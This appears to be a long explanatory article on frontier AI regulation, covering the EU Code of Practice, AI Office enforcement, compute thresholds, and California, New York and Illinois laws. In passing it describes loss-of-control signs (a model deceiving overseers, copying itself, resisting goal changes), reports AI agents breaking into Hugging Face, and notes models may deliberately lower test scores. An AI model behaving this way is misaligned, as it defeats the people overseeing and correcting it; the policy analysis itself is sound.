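Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not list them, and no engineer can run a test for harm to "society as a whole". The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from more than a thousand participants, among them the companies it would cover, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is for the top tier only, and it names four risks that every signatory has to examine:

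| Named risk | What the developer has to assess |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model could help with large, sophisticated attacks, for example on infrastructure |
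| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful people |

The first three closely resemble the examples of dangerous tasks in Biden's order. Because loss of control is included, a developer must now look for signs of the danger Musk described to the governors, such as a model that deceives its overseers, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

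A signatory must write a safety framework that states which levels of capability it will accept for each of the four risks and which safeguards each level requires. It then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and compares the results with the framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. It must also secure the model against theft, look for systemic risks beyond the four, and send a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

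Carey's main complaint is that this lets the companies that create the risks decide what counts as acceptable. The same was true of the promises in Seoul, and the Code borrows much from the frameworks that companies had already written. But a company that sets an absurdly generous limit now has to defend it to an authority that can reject it and impose a fine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed, less than two years after the fight over how binding rules would affect them. Their signing weakens the prediction that such rules would be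 unbearable, although Aleph Alpha had no publicly known model in the top tier and the Code lets companies set the most important limits themselves.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also restrict a model or remove it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could in principle face a fine that is a larger share of its turnover.

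A few days before these powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Its work became more urgent that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the two members of Parliament who led the negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes him urging the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

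The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright. That is about one request for each member of the evaluation unit, and reading the answers is much less work than testing the models. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it find problems that developers leave out.

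On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously spoken of a recall in connection with particular incidents. A recall could work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would do little about copies of a model like Llama that people have already downloaded.

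### The harms outside the tier

Fundamental-rights groups have long worried that a focus on the most powerful models would draw attention away from people whom ordinary software already harms. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, used a risk-scoring system that helped it wrongly accuse thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Such a system needs a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. Even when a large model causes the harm, the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most capable models. Kutterer points out that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as bias and threats to privacy, had already appeared in smaller models, and asks whether they would count as systemic however widespread they became.

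Early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of a top-tier model had to assess. A later draft listed risks to fundamental rights only for "potential consideration", and digital-rights groups in Brussels objected. Carey attributes the change to a preference for risks that engineers can measure. The final Code requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but does not include them among the four risks that developers must always assess.

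Defenders of the tier can reply that the Act addresses discrimination in its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, but the EU postponed those rules in June 2026. Parliament approved an amending law known as the digital omnibus on 16 June (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The omnibus also reduced some obligations for smaller organisations and banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

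The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the omnibus from the other direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the rules instead of correcting this. The systemic-risk tier did not cause the delay, and repealing the tier would not have brought the high-risk rules forward. But the rights groups' complaint about priorities has become harder to dismiss. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a model that might help someone build a weapon, while a person unfairly rejected by a hiring program must wait until at least December 2027 for the Act's high-risk rules to apply.

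## What cheaper training and reasoning models did to the compute thresholds

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones and that anyone could download. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long series of steps before it answers. DeepSeek made it by further training an earlier model, V3, which according to the company uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives V3's training compute:

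6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek's V3 took a third as much computation as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and a thirtieth as much as the American one. The extra training that produced R1 would have had to use twice as much computation as V3 to reach the EU's threshold, which is unlikely. R1 was close to the frontier, yet it probably fell below both thresholds, little more than a year after governments set them.

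Better training methods, more computation when answering, and learning from a stronger model can all make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. R1 benefited from at least two of these.

### The same performance for less computation

Researchers keep finding designs, training methods and data that reach the same performance with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured the rate of this progress using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of language models on standard collections of text. They added time to a scaling law to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

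From October 2023, when Biden signed his order, to December 2026 is 38 months, or 4.75 halvings:

10^26 / 2^4.75 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate, performance that once took enough computation to reach the American threshold now takes less than half the computation set by the EU threshold. On Clark's assumptions, the cost of the computing would fall from $104 million to about $4 million.

The result depends heavily on the halving time, for which Ho and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Their data also end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put scores from many tests on one scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year. The estimate ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, largely because the paper had only three families of Meta's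 Llama models to measure how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave the highest estimate.

| Estimate | Halving time | Compute in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 1.5 × 10^25 |
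| Ho and colleagues, central | 8 months | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 5 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central | 4.6 months | 3 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 2 months | 2 × 10^20 |

The model would still cross the EU's threshold on the slowest of these estimates. The fastest can hardly have held for the whole period, since about $250 of computing would now buy what cost $104 million in 2023. Tadepalli (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

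Progress has also been less steady than an average rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, counted in halvings, to a single change, the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022. The gains were also much smaller for small models. A regulator who lowered a threshold every eight months would therefore not be matching the actual pace of progress.

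### Computation spent on the answer

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it do more computation on each question. The model can reason at greater length, or produce many answers for software to choose from. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, brought this approach to wide attention. The extra computation does not count towards a training threshold.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos estimated how much training compute can be saved by using more computation on each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per answer usually saves about 99% of the training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of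 1,000 to 10,000. These savings hold only within limits, and the extra computation is needed for every answer. A company with millions of customers could not afford to make each answer a thousand times more expensive, but an attacker with one valuable target might be able to.

Reasoning models broke from the general trend less sharply than this suggests. In the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Yet a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly.

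### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more capable one, called the teacher. The new model's total does not include the computation used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce training computation by up to about tenfold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might perform like one trained from scratch with 5 × 10^25. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but it is unclear under its Act whether the teacher's own training counts when the teacher is below the threshold.

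Fine-tuning, which is further training on specially chosen data, adds little to a model's total training compute. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, it usually takes about 1% of the compute used in pre-training and seldom more than 14%. Fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can still raise a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would.

### How many models have crossed the lines

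Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that 33 models publicly disclosed by mid-2025 took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it could not confidently rule out another 22. Only xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, was clearly above the American threshold, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would also be above it if a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is correct. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, less than a month after Trump revoked Biden's order, so the reporting duty probably applied during much of its training.

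Many of these figures are rough, because Epoch AI often inferred the compute from benchmark scores when a developer disclosed too little. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, at an inferred 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could have been on either side of the EU's threshold. The method becomes even less reliable as training becomes more efficient, because a newer model needs less compute to earn the same score.

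The number of models above the thresholds will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It treated V3 and R1 as one model, so a law that counted every version separately would cover more. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. If the Commission's evaluation unit still had 36 staff, that would be roughly three to nine models per person.

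### The EU's review after DeepSeek

In spring 2025 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the threshold should change over time and that capability tests should supplement it. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* pointed out that a higher threshold would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while a lower one would recognise what DeepSeek had achieved. The Commission could also leave the threshold unchanged and designate a model like R1 individually.

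The EU's threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in 2026, according to *Beyond FLOPs*, a survey of compute-threshold laws by the American lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

The review was difficult because the threshold could serve two purposes. If it is meant to identify models above a fixed level of ability, it has to fall as training gets cheaper. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, it has to rise as developers build larger ones. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which supports the second reading, and Heim and Koessler interpret it that way. But a rising threshold could stop covering a model that could help someone make a pathogen, even though the model is no safer than before.

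### A measure of risk or a first filter

Hooker (2024) had argued the previous summer, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and R1 seemed to confirm this. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

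These comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters instead of operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one. Chinchilla, for example, used as much as the larger Gopher and outperformed it. Hooker's evidence on biology is more direct. The model xTrimoPGLM used about six times the 10^23 operations that triggered reporting under Biden's order, yet it did not seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided that lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

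In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", since compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. But they argue that compute only has to serve as an initial filter, and that tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment. Compute also suits this first step because a cloud provider can confirm how much was used without seeing the model's design.

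As with Biden's order, this reply answers the complaint that some large models are harmless better than the complaint that some small ones are dangerous, because nobody examines a model that falls below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and ability to be gradual, and thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They wrote this shortly before o1 appeared, and the hundredfold savings that Pistillo and Villalobos later estimated make them look overconfident.

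The case for watching large training runs still holds even if small models become capable. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the leading language models had consistently been trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. Other models then catch up. By October 2026, the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A threshold at the frontier can therefore give a government about half a year's warning of what many more people will soon be able to do. The government can use that time to prepare defences, but the threshold does not impose any duties on developers of the later models.

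Another objection is that thresholds encourage developers to stay below them. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, called them "yet another incentive to find ways to use less compute". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn feared that developers might stop training just below a threshold and release a model with more errors than necessary. But the cost of compute already gives companies a much stronger reason to use less of it. A developer that stops early without improving its methods also ends up with a less capable model, and probably a less dangerous one.

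### Whether the laws use it as a filter

Biden's order closely fits Heim and Koessler's description because it only required companies above the threshold to give the government information. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* criticized thresholds but called them "fine" for the temporary purpose of getting the largest developers to talk to the government. It considered them probably ineffective for anything that imposed costs on those developers.

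The EU's Act goes further, since developers whose models cross its compute threshold must also reduce risks and protect the models from theft. Heim and Koessler thought the threshold could still serve as a filter if the Code of Practice let test results determine the safeguards. The final Code largely does so, and developers can also argue that their models pose no systemic risk.

Since 2 January 2025, a US Treasury rule has prohibited certain American investments in Chinese companies' AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that investors must also notify the Treasury of certain deals above 10^23. As they describe it, the rule uses the compute count alone to determine whether a deal crosses a threshold, rather than to select models for further testing. V3's estimated compute would have required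 a notification but not triggered the ban, although its successor, R1, led officials in Brussels to reconsider their own threshold.

### What the proposed repairs would catch and miss

An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2025. It argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. The change would have left only one or two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list above the threshold. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below it, and R1's status would not have changed.

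Lowering the threshold as training gets cheaper would create the opposite problem, because the tier would include universities and small companies whose models would mostly be harmless. If the EU had halved its December 2023 threshold of 10^25 FLOP every eight months, the threshold would now be about 4 × 10^23, and a training run of that size would cost less than $500,000 on Clark's assumptions. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23.

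Hooker preferred a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with other measures, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to the median income. This would make regulators' workload predictable. But they would examine the top models even in a year when none was dangerous, and would miss some dangerous models in a year when there were many. Developers also could not know a model's rank before training it.

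Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the thresholds but change how compute is counted toward them. Regulators would adjust for the training compute saved when a model learns from another one (up to tenfold) or when a developer enlarges an existing model instead of starting again (20 to 76%). A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would then count as up to 5 × 10^25, enough to enter the EU's top tier. Regulators would also consider the compute a model uses to produce answers. In the United States, fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute.

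These corrections are only as reliable as the estimates behind them, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. The developer of a downloadable model can't know how much compute users will devote to generating answers. Heim and Koessler object to counting fine-tuning compute at all, because many companies fine-tune the same model and each would have to measure and report it. The industry submission adds that a small firm might enter the top tier by slightly modifying a model just below the threshold, without being told how much compute the original took. None of the corrections would catch a model like V3 if its compute total was low simply because it was trained efficiently.

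Capability tests could catch such a model, whatever its training cost, but they come too late to replace compute as the first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that results vary with small changes in the instructions, and that a company or the model itself can deliberately lower the score.

The details of such tests matter as much as the decision to use them. The industry submission proposed capability tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold, and a company would presumably choose whichever left its model out. It also proposed relaxing the draft Code's test for modified models. Under that test, a modified model counted as safely derived only if it scored no higher than the original on every leading benchmark of general ability. The submission would have required this only in a majority of relevant categories, of which it listed six. A modified model could then do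 much better at software engineering and at acting autonomously, the two categories most relevant to cyberattacks, and still pass that part of the test.

A more radical proposal is to regulate large AI companies instead of individual models. Once a developer's revenue or research spending passed a set amount, its duties would cover everything it built, including distilled models, reasoning models and systems it used only internally. Authorities could check the company's accounts, and the developer would gain nothing by keeping a training run just below a compute threshold. But the rule could miss a young company that builds a very capable model with little revenue, or anyone who modifies a model that is free to download. A test of revenue alone would also cover large firms whose models pose no unusual danger.

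| Repair | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the EU's line to 10^26 | The largest new training runs | Most models now in the tier, and efficient ones like R1 |
| Lower the line as training gets cheaper | Models as capable as the best of 2023 | Gains from computation spent on answers |
| Count reuse, fine-tuning and answers | Models that borrow from others or reason at length | Efficient models trained from scratch |
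| Test capabilities | Dangerous models of any size, if someone tests them | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
| Regulate large companies | Everything those companies build | Capable models from small developers |

Lawmakers can combine these triggers. California, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers that have both a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Requiring both spares small companies and ordinary models, but it also exempts a dangerous model from those duties if its compute or its developer's revenue is too low. A law that required only one of the two would miss fewer dangerous models but burden more companies. The EU comes closer to that approach because the Commission can also designate models below its compute threshold.

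## California, New York and Illinois, from liability and shutdown to published safety plans

In February 2024, while the Commerce Department was collecting its first answers under Biden's order, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a much stricter bill, in California. The order only required the largest developers to answer questions, while SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care, keep the ability to shut down their models, hire auditors and pay penalties for serious harm. The Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. It applies to models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations but mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. New York and Illinois have since adopted much of its text.

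### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Clark priced a flawless run of 10^26 operations at $69 million, so on his assumptions a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered. If the price of computing had halved, a model would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26. The cost test protected smaller companies, but it would also have raised the effective compute threshold as chips became cheaper.

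Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered training and copies the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

The developer then had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a human had committed them.

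The central duty was to take reasonable care, the standard courts apply in ordinary negligence cases. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its developer could not release it, or use it internally for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

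An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement. Owners of large computer clusters would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, a measure researchers had proposed in 2023.

Only the state attorney general could sue for breaches of these duties. If a breach caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later breaches. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, that meant up to $10 million for the first breach and up to $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order to stop the breach.

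### Supporters, opponents and amendments

The California Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer. The final votes in August were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

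Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill because they thought voluntary promises were too weak for risks this large. Elon Musk said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, seven years after he asked the governors for a regulator. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be left to Congress and that a state law could drive companies and engineers out of California.

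Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would damage open research by making the original developer responsible for what others did with its model. The bill's text partly supported her argument, because it required developers to take reasonable care over modified copies too. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a company that could not show its model was safe without them might have had to keep it private. But the bill's threshold, like the general one in Biden's order, was far above what university laboratories could afford.

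Wiener made several concessions. Early versions also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test would have adjusted for better training methods, but developers could not have applied it with confidence, and Wiener replaced it with the $100 million minimum. The March version would have set up a state entity to oversee the development of covered models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final bill instead proposed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would mainly have approved regulations, including updates to the compute threshold.

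In August Wiener also removed criminal penalties for false statements and changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to reasonable care. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties unless a breach had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for a bill that punished companies for harm instead of policing them beforehand, and after these changes it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI remained opposed.

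### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

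The first objection is a sound warning, but it is a reason to widen the law. A governor worried most about small dangerous models could have asked the Legislature to add a capability test. The second objection supports a narrower law and resembles IBM's argument in the Senate for regulating uses of AI. That argument is weaker for catastrophic harms like those in this bill.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and called for "severe consequences for bad actors". He did not object to audits, the shutdown duty or penalties. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill had mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That description plays down the duty of care and the ban on risky releases, but it fits the law Newsom signed a year later quite well.

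Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Li was one of its three leaders, and Anderljung, Bengio and Brundage were among those who gave feedback on its draft, so both sides of the argument over SB 1047 had some influence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, recommended a "trust but verify" approach and took no position on any bill. It favoured outside assessment, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents and more public information about safety practices. One of its historical examples was the tobacco industry, whose companies had known far more about the dangers of their products than they told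 the public.

Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, and in July 2025 he expanded it using the group's recommendations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). One version would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

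The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Frontier developers with less revenue, even if they have raised billions from investors, are exempt from those duties but must still publish basic facts about their models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

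A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards follow, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures unreleased models. It must comply with that framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them.

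A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Companies can apply these numbers more easily than SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties", but the numbers exclude harm that builds up over separate incidents. If a model defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each in separate incidents, the losses would total $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage either.

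A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another schedule the company chooses. The summaries are confidential, and a company that has made no assessment does not have to send one, a gap that Biden's order also had.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Change |
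|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Cost test replaced by a revenue test |
| Written safety plan | Before training, in enough detail for an outsider to check | Published and followed, with no minimum level of detail | Weakened |
| Reasonable care | Required, with a ban on release or internal use at unreasonable risk | Only a remark about "due care" in the introduction | Dropped |
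| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | None | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year | Company describes how it uses outside assessors | Dropped |
| Test results | Records that let others repeat the tests | Public summaries | Less detail, but more for the public |
| Risks from internal use | Same ban as for release | Confidential summaries | Weakened |
| Incident reports | Required | Required, usually with a longer deadline | Weakened |
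| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Weakened |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers | None | Dropped |
| Updates to the compute threshold | By regulation | Yearly recommendations to the Legislature | Weakened |
| Penalties | 10% or 30% of compute cost, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Lower, but available earlier |
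| CalCompute, a plan for public computing power | Included | Included | Kept |

SB 53's penalties can apply earlier than SB 1047's would have, but they are smaller. Under SB 53 the attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its published promises even if no one has been hurt, which SB 1047 would not generally have allowed. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine the same company up to 3%.

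The whistleblower chapter has a similar limit. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while training a model may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but a dangerous practice may be legal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow definition to late amendments.

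Newsom had called SB 1047 insufficiently adaptable and criticised its focus on large models. SB 53 has the same focus, and its compute threshold is harder to change than SB 1047's because changing it requires a new law. His stated reasons for the veto therefore do not explain why he signed one bill and rejected the other. The more important difference is that SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they handle risk but does not limit how much risk they may take. An injured person may still be able to sue for negligence under ordinary liability law, but California added no duty of care specific to frontier models.

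### New York replaces its bill, and Illinois adds auditors

In June 2025, the New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047. It barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required appropriate safeguards and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It did not require audits, and it omitted the March version's section on employees' rights.

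The RAISE Act as passed also applied to a model distilled from a covered one if the computing for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million. On Clark's assumptions, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the general threshold. The rule would therefore have covered some distilled models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the bill's text with one based on California's. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, the required safeguards and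 the rule on distilled models, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

Hochul had a point, because the Legislature had not defined "unreasonable" or "appropriate". But the new text leaves each company to write its own standard instead of defining the terms more precisely.

New York did add some provisions that California lacks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several important provisions of the earlier version survived. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers will pay for it. These developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies their owners and contacts. This slightly resembles the licence Altman proposed in 2023, but companies can file without passing a safety test. The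 office's rulemaking power may matter more, since it can consider further reporting and publication requirements without a new law.

Illinois went further on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026) reports that it contains the country's first requirement for annual independent audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The act expressly entitles state officials only to a redacted version, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report.

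| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Filing before operating a frontier model | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
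| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

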